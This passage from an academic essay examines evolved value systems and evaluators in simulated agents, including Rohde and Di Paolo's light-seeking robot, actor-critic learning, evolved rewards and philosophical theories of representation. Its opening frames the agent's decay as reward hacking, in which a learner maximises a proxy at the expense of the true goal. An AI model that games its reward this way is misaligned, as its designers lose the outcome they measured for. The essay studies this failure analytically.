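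Seen this way, the agent's decline is an instance of reward hacking, in which a learner does well on the measure it optimises but badly on the one its designers care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that a designer has in mind when choosing the measure. A proxy reward correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy is the average speed of traffic and the true aim is short commutes. The two are correlated with typical human drivers, but the correlation breaks down when a learner controls some of the cars and optimises for speed. $E$ fits the definition if closeness is the true reward and the original light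 seeking is the base policy.

Their remedy is to keep the learner near the base policy, and they prove that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They also argue that the penalty should depend on which states the learner visits as well as which actions it picks there. For the light-seeking agent, a penalty on changes to its three connections would have been tiny because the changes were tiny, whereas a penalty on visiting new places would have penalised the wide circle early on. But such a penalty would also have prevented the agent from ever learning to do anything very different from what it already did.

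Di Paolo and colleagues also use "semantic drift" for cases in which the body changes without any learning. They describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until their metabolism depends on an amount that would kill most people. An internal detector that had always correctly classed the drug as poison would now be wrong, though the detector itself had not changed.

### When steering depends on the estimator

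In both of these experiments the estimator had no outgoing connections. Rohde and Di Paolo also evolved agents in which the estimator could send signals to other neurons, to find out how a network might use it. The most common result was a connection from the estimator to itself, which improved the estimate but did not help the agent seek light.

In some of the networks, though, light seeking depended crucially on the estimator. These agents used the familiar strategy of approaching in short left turns, which requires a signal to the wheels when the lamp has left the right sensor's field. The estimator's output happens to be higher when the right sensor is off than when it is on, so the network used it as that signal. The estimator only relayed the right sensor's reading in inverted form. According to Rohde and Di Paolo, its output inhibited the right motor. They presumably mean the neuron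 that drives the right wheel backwards, since slowing the right wheel would turn the agent to the right.

Someone who recorded from such a network without knowing its wiring would find a neuron that tracks success and whose removal ruins the behaviour. These findings would suggest a value system, but in a network that nobody designed, the removal shows only that the behaviour depends on the neuron, not what the neuron contributes. Cutting the value circuits of Darwin IV, the block-sorting robot, produced the same kind of evidence, but its experimenters had further grounds for their interpretation because they had designed the circuits.

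Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that a correspondence between neural activity and a meaningful variable may be "plainly accidental". That goes a little too far for their own agents, since the fitness formula selected for the correspondence. The accident was that the agents came to use the same neuron for steering, in a way that had nothing to do with nearness. The agents also did not need to learn anything to find a lamp. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that a follow-up would need a task in which the agent must adapt over a long period. Only such a task could show whether a network would use a progress signal to guide that adaptation.

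### Fixed movement and evolving movement

Agents that evolved both to seek light and to estimate their progress were clearly worse at seeking light than agents that evolved only to seek it. Rohde and Di Paolo first suspected a trade-off, in which an agent has to move less efficiently to make its progress easier to judge.

To test this, they started evolution with agents that were already good at finding lamps and selected for both abilities. The steering kept evolving along with the estimator in one condition and was fixed in the other. Both the approach score $F_D$ and the estimation score $F_E$ were higher on average when the steering was fixed. They had expected the opposite, because agents whose steering could evolve could adjust their movements to suit the estimator.

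The result for $F_D$ is not very surprising, because the fixed agents began as good light seekers and could not get worse. The difference in $F_E$ must come from the search, because every solution available with the steering fixed was also available with it free. In the example runs that Rohde and Di Paolo plot, the scores are much noisier when the steering evolves, and good solutions repeatedly appear and then deteriorate. A mutation that slightly alters the steering also alters what the sensor readings indicate, so an estimator that worked for the parent may not work for the offspring. They infer that estimation can get beyond a certain level only if the sensorimotor coupling is completely fixed, and that the estimator's sensitivity to changes in steering is why light seeking decayed so fast once $E$ was in control.

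The inference holds for their set-up, as they say, but some of the noise may come from the search procedure. The mutations had a magnitude of 0.7 on genes that ranged from 0 to 1. Smaller mutations, or a rule that always kept the best agent unchanged, might have let the steering and the estimator improve together.

One of the agents Rohde and Di Paolo started from was good at finding lamps, but its strategy did not seem to allow any estimate of progress. They mention it only in a footnote and don't describe the strategy. An agent that drove straight at every lamp would pose this problem for an estimator without memory. They take the exception as a sign that movement must accommodate judgement to some extent. If so, their first suspicion wasn't entirely wrong, though a single case can't show how common the problem is.

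### Is an embodied value system a contradiction?

From these results, Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a *contradictio in adjecto*, a contradiction between a noun and its adjective. They argue that a brain structure whose activity tracks success can be part of the sensorimotor loop, in which case the meaning of its activity depends on how the agent moves, or it can be a value system, which evaluates situations on its own and rewires the agent accordingly. It can't be both, because rewiring the agent changes the movements on which that meaning depends. They call the result "anarchy of development".

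Rohde and Di Paolo argue that a value system can work only if it is completely separate from behaviour and its meaning is specified in advance. They grant that robot builders can arrange this. Di Paolo and colleagues, who call the decay of light seeking "hardly surprising", likewise accept that value systems worked in robots with a limited range of behaviour, such as those of Verschure and colleagues. But a living body constantly replaces its material, and they ask how any part of it could keep its wiring and meaning fixed. Rohde and Di Paolo add that a fixed value system could never produce new values for situations the agent's ancestors never met. They don't deny that brains contain structures like those researchers call value systems, or that these structures matter for adaptation, only that meaning is located in them.

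The argument also requires that nothing corrects the value system as behaviour changes. This was true in the experiment because Rohde and Di Paolo froze the estimator. They had reason to, since Sporns and Edelman had described value systems as specified in the embryo. But Friston, Tononi and colleagues in Edelman's group had already simulated a value system whose signals could change its own inputs, in *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994). Initially neutral cues acquired value in this way, and the model learned to turn its eye towards a stimulus better than it did with fixed inputs. It also learned to tell sounds apart without any direct positive reinforcement.

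Sporns (2001), in *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, put a value system that could change with experience into a mobile robot called Darwin V. At first only the "taste" of an object activated the value system. Striped objects tasted good and objects with blobs tasted bad. As the robot explored, connections from its visual system to the value system changed, until the sight of an object could trigger a value signal. The robot then approached or avoided objects by sight alone. When a sound regularly came before a bad object, the robot learned to reject the object on hearing the sound. With acquired value disabled, value signals no longer transferred to earlier cues, and learned avoidance faded quickly.

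Darwin V is a problem for the claim of contradiction. Its value system was embodied, received visual input that depended on where the robot went, and changed through its own signals, yet the robot's behaviour did not collapse. Taste kept it on course. A robot has to reach an object to taste it, but the taste does not depend on the robot's route, so taste can correct a visual cue that has become misleading. Rohde and Di Paolo could answer that taste is itself a fixed, pre-specified value, and that Darwin V learned only new signs of existing values. That is true, but it makes their conclusion much weaker, because an embodied value system would then be possible as long as some part of it stays reliable while behaviour changes.

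### Evaluators that keep learning

Reinforcement learning offers a more general reply. A value function $V^\pi$ is by definition relative to a policy, so it is no defect in an evaluator that its estimates are right for only one way of behaving. The usual way to handle this is actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state under that policy. After each step the same temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ adjusts both:

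$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad h(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow h(s_t, a_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

Here $h(s, a)$ is the actor's tendency to take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set how fast the critic and the actor learn. Both the critic and the actor therefore adapt, as Wörgötter notes in *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*.

Suppose the light-seeking agent had a critic of this kind and received a reward only when it touched a lamp. Suppose also that the critic's estimate for "light on the left sensor only" started at 0.8, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $\alpha$ was 0.1. If the agent drifted into the wide circle, it would stay in that state without any reward, and the first error would be

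$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.08$$

Each step would reduce the estimate by 1 per cent, so it would fall to about 0.29 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 300. The same negative errors would weaken the actor's tendency to keep circling.

In the actual experiment, $E$ had to serve two purposes that reinforcement learning keeps separate. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how this is usually done when training language models. A reward model scores finished answers and stays fixed so that the objective doesn't change. A critic predicts the score that the current policy can expect, so it has to keep learning as the policy changes. Rohde and Di Paolo used $E$ as a fixed objective, like a reward model, even though it was accurate only under one policy, like a critic.

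That combination fails even when the value function is accurate in every state. In the corridor example, the values on the way to the lamp were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If selection favoured the highest average of these frozen values, the walk to the lamp would score about 0.90, while an agent that stopped one step short and stayed there would score 1 without ever reaching the lamp or earning any reward. This agent knows exactly where it is, and its value function doesn't depend on quirks of its senses. So the decay of light seeking doesn't show that embodiment is the cause, because a frozen value function leads to the same failure when a search maximises it.

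A critic must train in step with the policy, which takes a lot of compute, and it still lags behind. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this a "coupling dilemma" in *$V_0$*. They propose an evaluator that needs no retraining because it receives the policy's recent record, a list of tasks with its success or failure on each, as an extra input. They tested how well evaluators could tell which tasks a language model would solve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one small model, their evaluator scored 0.89 during the first pass through the training data, while an ordinary critic scored 0.71. But an ordinary critic can catch up. For another model, the gap almost closed over the whole of training, at 0.904 against 0.898.

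An evaluator can also receive the policy as input. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) reviews several versions of this idea, including one by Faccio and colleagues from 2020 that takes the policy's parameters as input. For the light-seeking agent, the parameters would be the three connection strengths. An estimator that received them could in principle treat light on the left as a sign of nearness when the agent turns sharply but not when it turns gently.

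None of this removes the need for a reward. Wörgötter points out that temporal-difference methods depend on someone placing the rewards appropriately, which requires prior knowledge of the problem and the goal. Having the agent generate its own rewards, for example from the taste of food, helps less than it seems to, because how rewarding food is depends on hunger, tiredness and fear. Wörgötter instead does without rewards. A robot starts with a reflex, such as backing away when it touches an obstacle, and learns to respond earlier, when its range finder detects the obstacle. But someone still chose a reflex that backs away, and Wörgötter acknowledges that the evaluation is implicit in the direction of the response.

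Rohde and Di Paolo could therefore say that actor-critic learning just moves the ghost from the critic to the reward. They would have a point, but the reward only has to register a few events correctly, such as touching a lamp, which is much easier than tracking progress on the way there, as $E$ had to. A touch sensor can register contact after almost any path, though the worry about bodies that change applies to touch sensors too.

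### A fairer test

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its authors drew. One well-understood agent is enough to show that a signal can track success accurately, come from neurons that play no part in steering, and still be useless for guiding learning. Anyone who finds such a signal in a brain or a robot therefore needs further evidence before calling its source a value system.

The 2006 experiment isn't enough to show that embodied value systems are impossible. Researchers could test that claim by repeating the experiment with an estimator that keeps learning from an occasional reward for touching a lamp, while its output guides changes in the steering. Its inputs would still come only from the two light sensors and the touch sensor, so it would be as embodied as the original. The new estimator should also have some memory, because the original could not tell a near lamp on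 the left from a distant one, and relearning alone would not fix that. The experimenters could then vary how fast the estimator learns relative to the steering. If light seeking decayed at every ratio, that would support the claim that an embodied value system is a contradiction. If light seeking survived whenever the estimator learned fast enough, the problem in 2006 was that the estimator had been frozen while the steering changed.

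Changing the body during the test, by gradually weakening the touch sensor or swapping the light sensors, would address the worry about living organisms more directly. Starting from many evolved agents and counting how many of their estimators drift would also help. The original estimator evolved to be accurate, and its evolution did not favour a signal that would stay useful once the agent began to learn from it.

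## Evolved evaluators that guide learning

More than a decade before the light-seeking agent, Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, evolved simulated creatures with evaluators that guided their learning. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees and walls. Each had two neural networks. The action network turned sensory input into moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network turned sensory input into a single number rating the creature's current situation, and it stayed fixed for life. Genes set the evaluation network and the action network's starting state.

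During its life, each creature repeated three steps:

1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. If the rating has gone up since the previous step, the action network changes so that the last move becomes more likely in that kind of situation. If the rating has gone down, the move becomes less likely.
3. The action network chooses the next move, with some randomness so that the creature tries alternatives.

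A creature's health and energy determined whether it died or reproduced, and no fitness formula checked the evaluation network's ratings against anything. A bad evaluation network therefore reduced the number of offspring a creature had only by teaching it bad habits. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to last longer than populations with only one. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that evaluation was fairly easy in this world because the network received health and energy as inputs.

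Even so, evaluation and fitness diverged in one case. The creatures evolved an inborn skill at evading carnivores, while the genes that should have taught them to evade carnivores became maladapted. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues) quotes Ackley and Littman's explanation that the action network "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". A creature that flees carnivores from birth does not need to learn to, so a mutation that spoils its rating of carnivores does not reduce its fitness. Mutation changed the evaluator itself in this case, whereas in Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment the estimator stayed the same while the behaviour changed.

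### Inaccurate evaluators can still teach

Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether evolution could find a useful evaluator without such convenient inputs. They built three abstract worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. In one, called small-world, a state is worth +1 if its number is divisible by 4, −1 if dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives only the state's number in binary and never any information about what the state is worth.

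In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, the action network has two output units, which together spell out one of the four actions as a pair of bits. After the agent acts, a fixed evaluator rates the new state $s'$ with a number $v(s')$ between 0 and 1. Training then moves each output unit towards a target:

$$\text{target}_i = \begin{cases} b_i & \text{if } v(s') > 0.5 \\ 1 - b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

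where $b_i$ is the bit that unit $i$ has just produced. The learning rate is ten times higher after a good rating than after a bad one. That is sensible with four actions, since finding out that one of them is wrong doesn't reveal which of the other three is right.

Under this rule, an evaluator's correlation with fitness is a poor measure of how well it guides learning. Suppose an evaluator rates three states worth −1, 0 and +1 at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is perfect, but every rating is below 0.5, so the agent learns to avoid whatever it does. Another evaluator rates the same states at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. Its correlation is about 0.4, but it rates only the best state above 0.5.

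The evolved evaluators were far from accurate. Over ten runs in each world, their average correlation with fitness levelled off near 0.25 in one world and 0.4 in another, and reached just over 0.7 in small-world. Learning reliably helped only in small-world. After 200 generations, agents there with 500 rounds of practice had an average fitness score of 0.63, compared with 0.44 for agents with entirely inborn behaviour. Batali and Grundy's explanation is that in small-world it is fairly easy to tell which states are good and to find out where actions lead, but harder to find the right actions directly. Evolution can therefore provide the ability to recognise good states, and agents can learn which actions lead to them. They also found that the evaluators made systematic errors, some of which improved behaviour.

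Batali and Grundy's simulations also show the shielding effect. In one design, the agent predicts how its evaluator will rate the result of each action and favours the actions with the best predicted ratings. By generation 400, these agents did better at birth than their ancestors in generation 20 had done after 100 rounds of learning. When Batali and Grundy gave every newborn a random prediction network, so that it had to learn everything, the agents did much worse, but their evaluators correlated better with fitness. In the design with two output units, the same change left the evaluators about as accurate as before. Inborn skill can therefore allow an evaluator to stay inaccurate, though it doesn't always do so.

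### What evolution chooses to reward

Damoulas and colleagues suspected that inherited behaviour caused the trouble, so their simulated animals inherit only what they call a sense of valency, a set of rewards for changes in the state of their own bodies. An animal has one or two drives, such as energy, each with a level between 0.1 and 1. The level falls by itself, and each action raises it by 0.1, lowers it by 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. The genes assign a reward to each change, and the animal uses Q-learning to find which actions bring rewards. The experimenters then start the animal at the lowest level and score how well it fills the drive and keeps it full. For comparison, they also evolved animals that inherited the values of their actions directly and did not learn.

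With one drive and a stable world, both methods produced perfect animals. With two drives and a score that tolerated no wasted actions, evolution alone had not produced one after 50,000 generations. The difference grew when Damoulas and colleagues reversed the effect of every action in each new generation. Only the animals that learned could adapt, because a reward for a rising drive was still right after a reversal. Any preference for an action that an animal inherited was already wrong when it was born. Even when the reversals came only every 600 generations, the fitness of the animals without learning dropped suddenly each time.

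The light-seeking agent had no signal as dependable as the drive level. A full drive means the same thing however the animal filled it, whereas light on the left indicated nearness only if the agent moved in the usual way. But the animals also had an easy task, because they sensed the drive level directly, the score measured that same level, and the reversals never affected the connection between the two.

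Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did away with the score. Their agents search for food in a walled space. An agent's chance of dying goes up as it ages and as its energy runs low, and its chance of having a child goes up with its energy. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is the strength of its motor output. A child inherits the two weights with small random changes. Its behaviour, however, starts from a random network, and it has to learn everything by pursuing its rewards. Inborn skill therefore can't shield a bad reward in this design.

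The weights began near 0 and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive almost everywhere in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, as Kanagawa and Doya had expected, since moving uses energy. In the other two it was large and positive. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents by encouraging them before they have found any food, but can make experienced foragers waste energy. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was very easy to find, even the reward for food hardly evolved.

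In another world, some of the food was poisonous, and the agents could tell it apart from normal food. Eating poison lost them energy (the paper gives the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another, compared with a gain of 1 from normal food), yet the reward for eating it was positive in most runs, probably because the poison did them little harm. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate them in that proportion would gain 3 units from every four items and lose at most 0.6, or a fifth of its intake. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the most important reward evolves reliably, while less important ones can vary like personal tastes. In most runs, an observer who used these agents' rewards to judge what was good for them would therefore be wrong about the poison, though right about normal food.

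### Learning without a separate evaluator

Batali and Grundy argue that at least one evaluator has to be innate. Something must guide learning, and if that guide is itself learned, something else must guide that learning, so the regress has to stop at a guide the agent didn't learn. This is a sound argument for an unlearned guide, but the guide doesn't have to be a rating of good and bad.

In 1993 Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved self-teaching networks, in which some outputs move the agent and other outputs tell the first ones what they should have been. In its simplest form the rule is

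$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - o_i)\,x_j$$

where $o_i$ is a motor output, $t_i$ is the teaching output paired with it, $x_j$ is a sensory input and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A reward rates a move after the agent has made it, whereas a teaching output specifies which move to make. It could be high or low in a good situation, depending on what the agent should do there, so it need not correlate with success at all. According to Batali and Grundy, the evolved teaching signals were unpredictable but useful. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Learning and Evolution*, see both kinds of network as solutions to one problem. An agent's senses constantly deliver information, but very little of it says directly how well the agent is doing or how it should change. Evolution can turn that information into rewards or into teaching signals.

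Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, left the choice of guide entirely to evolution. Their agent moves through a branching maze with two decision points and four end points, one of which is the goal. It has 100 attempts, and at some moment between the 35th and the 65th the goal moves. Evolution scores the agent by the reward it collects, but the agent's network never receives the reward. It receives only a compressed version of what the agent sees, which at the goal includes a bright square. The network can contain modulatory neurons, which control how fast the connections to other neurons change:

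$$\Delta w_{ij} = m_i\,\alpha\,(A\,a_i a_j + B\,a_j + C\,a_i + D)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities, and $m_i$ is the modulatory activity that reaches neuron $i$. Evolution sets the constants $\alpha$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ along with the wiring. The modulatory activity has the same place in this rule as the value signal in the rule for Edelman's simulated brains, except that nobody designed a value system to produce it.

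After 200 generations, the agents could find the goal and return to it after it had moved. Some networks contained neurons that responded to the bright square. In one network, some of these neurons had positive activity when the square was visible and negative activity when it wasn't, and others did the reverse. These neurons resemble the light-seeking agent's estimator, but no part of the fitness function selected for them directly. They evolved because agents that could use the square collected more reward.

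Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues recorded the reward neurons but don't report silencing them, so the recordings can't establish that these neurons guided the changes in the connections. Some evolved networks also didn't appear to have reward neurons. An agent can apparently solve the task with its response to the square spread over many neurons, or in some other form that recordings from single neurons don't reveal.

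Yamauchi and Beer, and later Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, went further by evolving networks whose connection weights never change. In a typical task, an agent has to find out whether a landmark is on the same side as its goal or the opposite side, and then use the landmark to find the goal. Nolfi and Floreano write that Yamauchi and Beer's networks give "the external appearance of performing reinforcement learning".

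A single neuron is enough to show how that is possible. Suppose a CTRNN neuron excites itself with strength 10 and has a bias of −5. Without other input, its activation $a$ settles where

$$a = 10\,\sigma(a - 5)$$

The equation has two stable solutions, at about 0.07 and 9.93. The activation settles at the lower one if it starts below 5 and at the higher one if it starts above 5. A brief input, such as contact with the goal while the landmark is nearby, can push the activation above 5, and it then stays high after the input ends. If the neuron's output affects the steering, the agent behaves differently from then on.

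The contact carries the information that a reward would have carried. But the network has no output that learning is set up to raise, so the agent has nothing to exploit the way the light seeker exploited $E$. The disadvantage is that evolution has to build both ways of behaving in advance, so the agent can switch between two uses of a landmark but can't learn a third this way. The animals with evolved rewards could learn whichever action happened to fill their drives.

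### Does selection prevent semantic drift?

In all these designs, evolution judges a learning signal by its results. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a definition by Satinder Singh and colleagues that makes this exact. Slightly simplified, the best reward function for an agent is

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle L(R),\, E \rangle}\big[\,F(h, E)\,\big]$$

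where $E$ is now the environment, $h$ is the course the agent's behaviour takes when it learns from reward $R$ by the learning method $L$, and $F$ is the fitness that results. The definition doesn't require $R$ to be high when the agent is doing well. Rohde and Di Paolo's formula for the estimator required exactly that, and left learning out.

This would have made a difference to the light seeker. Suppose its estimator had rewired the steering during each agent's life, and fitness had depended only on closeness to the lamps. An agent whose estimator favoured light on the left would have learned to drive in the same wide circle and had few offspring. Selection would then have acted on each estimator through the behaviour it produced. Selection might still have failed to find a good estimator, because two on-off light sensors provide so little information.

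But selection can remove failures only after they happen. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) shows this unusually clearly. Simulated creatures eat, reproduce and learn continuously, and at the start they also receive a reward for collecting useless coins. A mother compares how much of each reward she has collected with how much she expected at her age. If she has collected more, she passes on a higher reward for that activity, and if less, a lower one. Offspring therefore inherit the effects of their mother's experience, so natural selection is not the only process shaping their rewards. The rule also doesn't distinguish good activities from bad ones, so a mother who happens to collect more coins than expected makes coins more rewarding for her children.

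Bailey then increased the supply of coins until collecting them left too little time for food and mating. The table shows how many populations survived. The creatures could learn throughout, and in some conditions their genes, which set traits such as body size and lifespan, could also evolve.

| Rewards | Genes | Slower increase in coins | Faster increase in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
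| Fixed | Evolving | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Updated by mothers | Fixed | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Updated by mothers | Evolving | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the surviving populations with fixed genes, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. In some family lines it rose at first, but mothers who collected many coins had fewer offspring on average, so those lines were dying out. All the creatures share one learned policy, and Bailey compares the inherited rewards to votes on how the population should behave. As the lines with rising coin rewards shrank, they had less influence on that policy.

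This kind of correction takes generations, and a population may die out first. When Bailey made each coin a weak poison, 9 of 12 populations survived. When each coin drained a lot of energy and cut the chance of reproducing to a tenth, all 12 died out.

So selection does not stop drift, but over many generations it can leave individuals whose evaluators hold up well under the learning that their ancestors went through. This protection extends only to the circumstances those ancestors faced. If an evaluator evolved in agents with short lives, selection has never tested it against the behaviour that a much longer period of learning might produce. Other agents can also change the circumstances. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour alters what is good for the rest, so there is no fixed reward function for evolution to settle on. They avoid the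 problem by calculating each agent's reward from the survival of the agents' genes, and admit that this is possible only in a simulation.

Shielding weakens the protection further, because selection acts on an evaluator only while agents still learn something important from it. An evaluator may have evolved because it taught an agent's ancestors to avoid predators, but no longer teach the agent to avoid them. This is awkward for any theory that defines a signal's meaning by what selection favoured it for. To measure how much protection remains, researchers could take agents from late in evolution, start them with random behaviour, let them live far longer than their ancestors did, and record whether they first learn to do well and then get worse.

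## What a signal must do to represent value

The light seeker's estimator tracked progress closely, but learning from it was disastrous. Batali and Grundy's evolved evaluators tracked fitness only roughly but guided learning well in small-world. If representing value only meant tracking success, the estimator would represent value better than the evaluators, which seems backwards. Philosophers have proposed several further requirements, and these agents are simple enough to check against each one.

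### Information and use

The weakest requirement is that the signal carry information. A signal $Y$ carries information about a condition $X$ if knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The amount, in bits, is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the initial uncertainty about $X$ (1 bit for a fair coin toss) and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left over for someone who knows $Y$.

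By this standard, representations are everywhere, since even the hot car engine carries information about the mountain pass. The philosopher William Ramsey objected to this in 2007 with his "job description challenge", which Ward (2026) sets out in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Ramsey holds that a state is a representation only if it does a representation's job, so that its content is "in some way pertinent to how it is used". He therefore denies that receptors, his term for states that something in the environment reliably triggers, are representations. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody would say its role is to represent them. Other philosophers think he dismisses receptors too quickly, and that a receptor can represent something if it belongs to a cognitive system.

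Ruth Millikan's theory defines a representation partly by how it is used. A representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On this view, the listeners' response determines what each call represents. The call is true in the circumstances where that response would help them survive.

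The idle estimator has a producer but no consumer inside the agent, though a consumer can be outside the organism. Ward's examples of representations include the markings on flowers that show insects where to land. The experimenters' scoring program responded to $E$, so perhaps that program was the consumer.

The comparison fails because an insect uses the marking to find the nectar, whereas the program already had the agent's position and checked $E$ against the true closeness. Only Rohde and Di Paolo could have used $E$ to find out how the agent was doing, by looking at their plots.

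### Selection and the possibility of error

A representation can be wrong, and correlation alone doesn't explain how. If a signal stood for whatever usually goes with it, someone could redescribe any apparent error as a correct report of something else. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains error as a kind of malfunction. The "proper function" of a type of thing is, roughly, what it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. It needn't perform that function often. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even though it may fire uselessly many times for each time it does so.

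Theories that derive content from functions of this kind are known as teleosemantics, and they differ over which mechanism's function determines content. For Millikan and Papineau, it is the consumer, the mechanism that uses the representation. For Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), it is the producer, and a sensory state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases content on correlations between states and conditions that help explain how a system performs a task that evolution or learning has stabilised.

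None of the three theories fits the idle estimator well. The estimator has a clear history of selection, since it survived only because $E$ matched closeness. But in an animal, selection favours such a match because of what the animal does with it. For example, a toad whose cells respond to prey catches more prey. The estimator's match only raised the light seeker's score. Millikan's theory gives $E$ no content because $E$ has no consumer, and Shea's has no use of $E$ to explain. Neander's theory does allow $E$ content, but that content would probably be a lamp on the left, not nearness, because the estimator responds only to the pattern of light on the sensors.

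Rohde and Di Paolo's term "semantic drift" also presupposes one side of this dispute. If a signal means whatever it currently correlates with, the meaning of $E$ changed when the agents began driving in wide circles. If its meaning comes from past selection, the meaning stayed the same and $E$ became increasingly wrong, because an output of 0.8 still meant "close" when the agent was far away.

### Information that the sensors lack

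Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry". As Garner and Egbert describe the idea in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, such a problem either involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or requires the agent to treat similar inputs differently and very different inputs alike. Judging distance with on-off light sensors seems to meet the second condition, since a near lamp and a far one can produce the same reading. The light seeker avoids this difficulty by moving in a way that usually makes the readings differ.

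Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turned the idea behind the first condition into a measurement. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal states are a copy of what comes through the lens. Their measure $R$ is the information that an agent's internal states $M$ share with the world $W$, beyond what its sensor states $S$ already supply:

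$$R = I(W;M \mid S) = H(W \mid S) - H(W \mid M, S)$$

They tested $R$ on agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so five of the eight possible readings could come from either a small or a large block. An agent therefore had to compare readings from at least two moments. Over 10,000 generations, $R$ rose in both kinds of network they evolved. The networks' internal states also shared more information with the state of the world two steps earlier than with its current state, which suggests memory.

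For the light seeker, $R$ is close to zero. Suppose that a lamp stays on for 700 steps, of which the agent spends 100 scanning, 300 approaching and 300 circling. During the approach, the right sensor is off for 75 steps. Let $W$ be whether the agent is circling the lamp. Before anyone looks at $E$, the uncertainty about this is 0.99 bits. After someone looks at $E$, uncertainty remains only for the 375 steps on which it is 0.8, and the agent is circling on 300 of those:

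$$H(W \mid E) = \frac{375}{700} \times 0.72 \approx 0.39$$

So $E$ carries about 0.60 bits of information about whether the agent has arrived. But the two sensor readings leave exactly the same 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and because they already determine $E$, adding $E$ to them removes none of it:

$$R = 0.39 - 0.39 = 0$$

In the real agent, $R$ is probably a little above zero, because neurons take time to respond. $E$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 for a short while after the right sensor switches off. An intermediate value means the switch was recent, which makes it more likely that the agent is still approaching. A slower estimator that averaged the flicker of the right sensor could recover more of the missing 0.39 bits, but this agent has no slow neurons.

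The measure has two limits that matter for value. First, $R$ can be high even if the network doesn't use the information it stores. A neuron that stored the direction of the previous lamp but had no outgoing connections would raise $R$ as much as a useful memory. Marstaller and colleagues try to link $R$ to use by showing that it correlates with fitness. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 200 evolved networks built from logic gates, but −0.10 across 200 conventional neural networks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Second, the experimenters had to decide which features of the world to count. They chose four, including the block's size and direction, and acknowledge that the choice reflects their own view of what matters.

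The other limit is that $R$ can be zero for a signal that guides learning. The evaluators in small-world received the number of the current state and rated it. That number already determines the state and its value, so the rating adds no information about $W$ and $R$ is zero. The evaluator contributes the "knowledge" that state 8 is good and state 5 is bad, but that knowledge is stored in connection strengths that stay constant throughout the agent's life, and $R$ counts only what varies. The measure therefore detects what an agent has picked up and retained but misses what evolution built in.

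### Four signals compared

The table applies the requirements to the idle estimator, the estimator that relayed the right sensor's reading to a wheel, the frozen estimator that directed further evolution, and the evaluators that evolved to guide learning.

| Requirement | Idle readout | Relay neuron | Frozen signal | Evolved evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information about success | Yes, on the usual path | Yes, on the usual path | Less as behaviour changes | Usually, but roughly |
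| Has a consumer | No | Yes, a motor neuron | Yes, the selection procedure | Yes, the learning rule |
| Selected for that use | No | Yes, for steering | No | Yes, for guiding learning |
| Can be wrong about success | Only by the scoring formula | Its use concerns steering, not success | Only by its earlier function | Yes |
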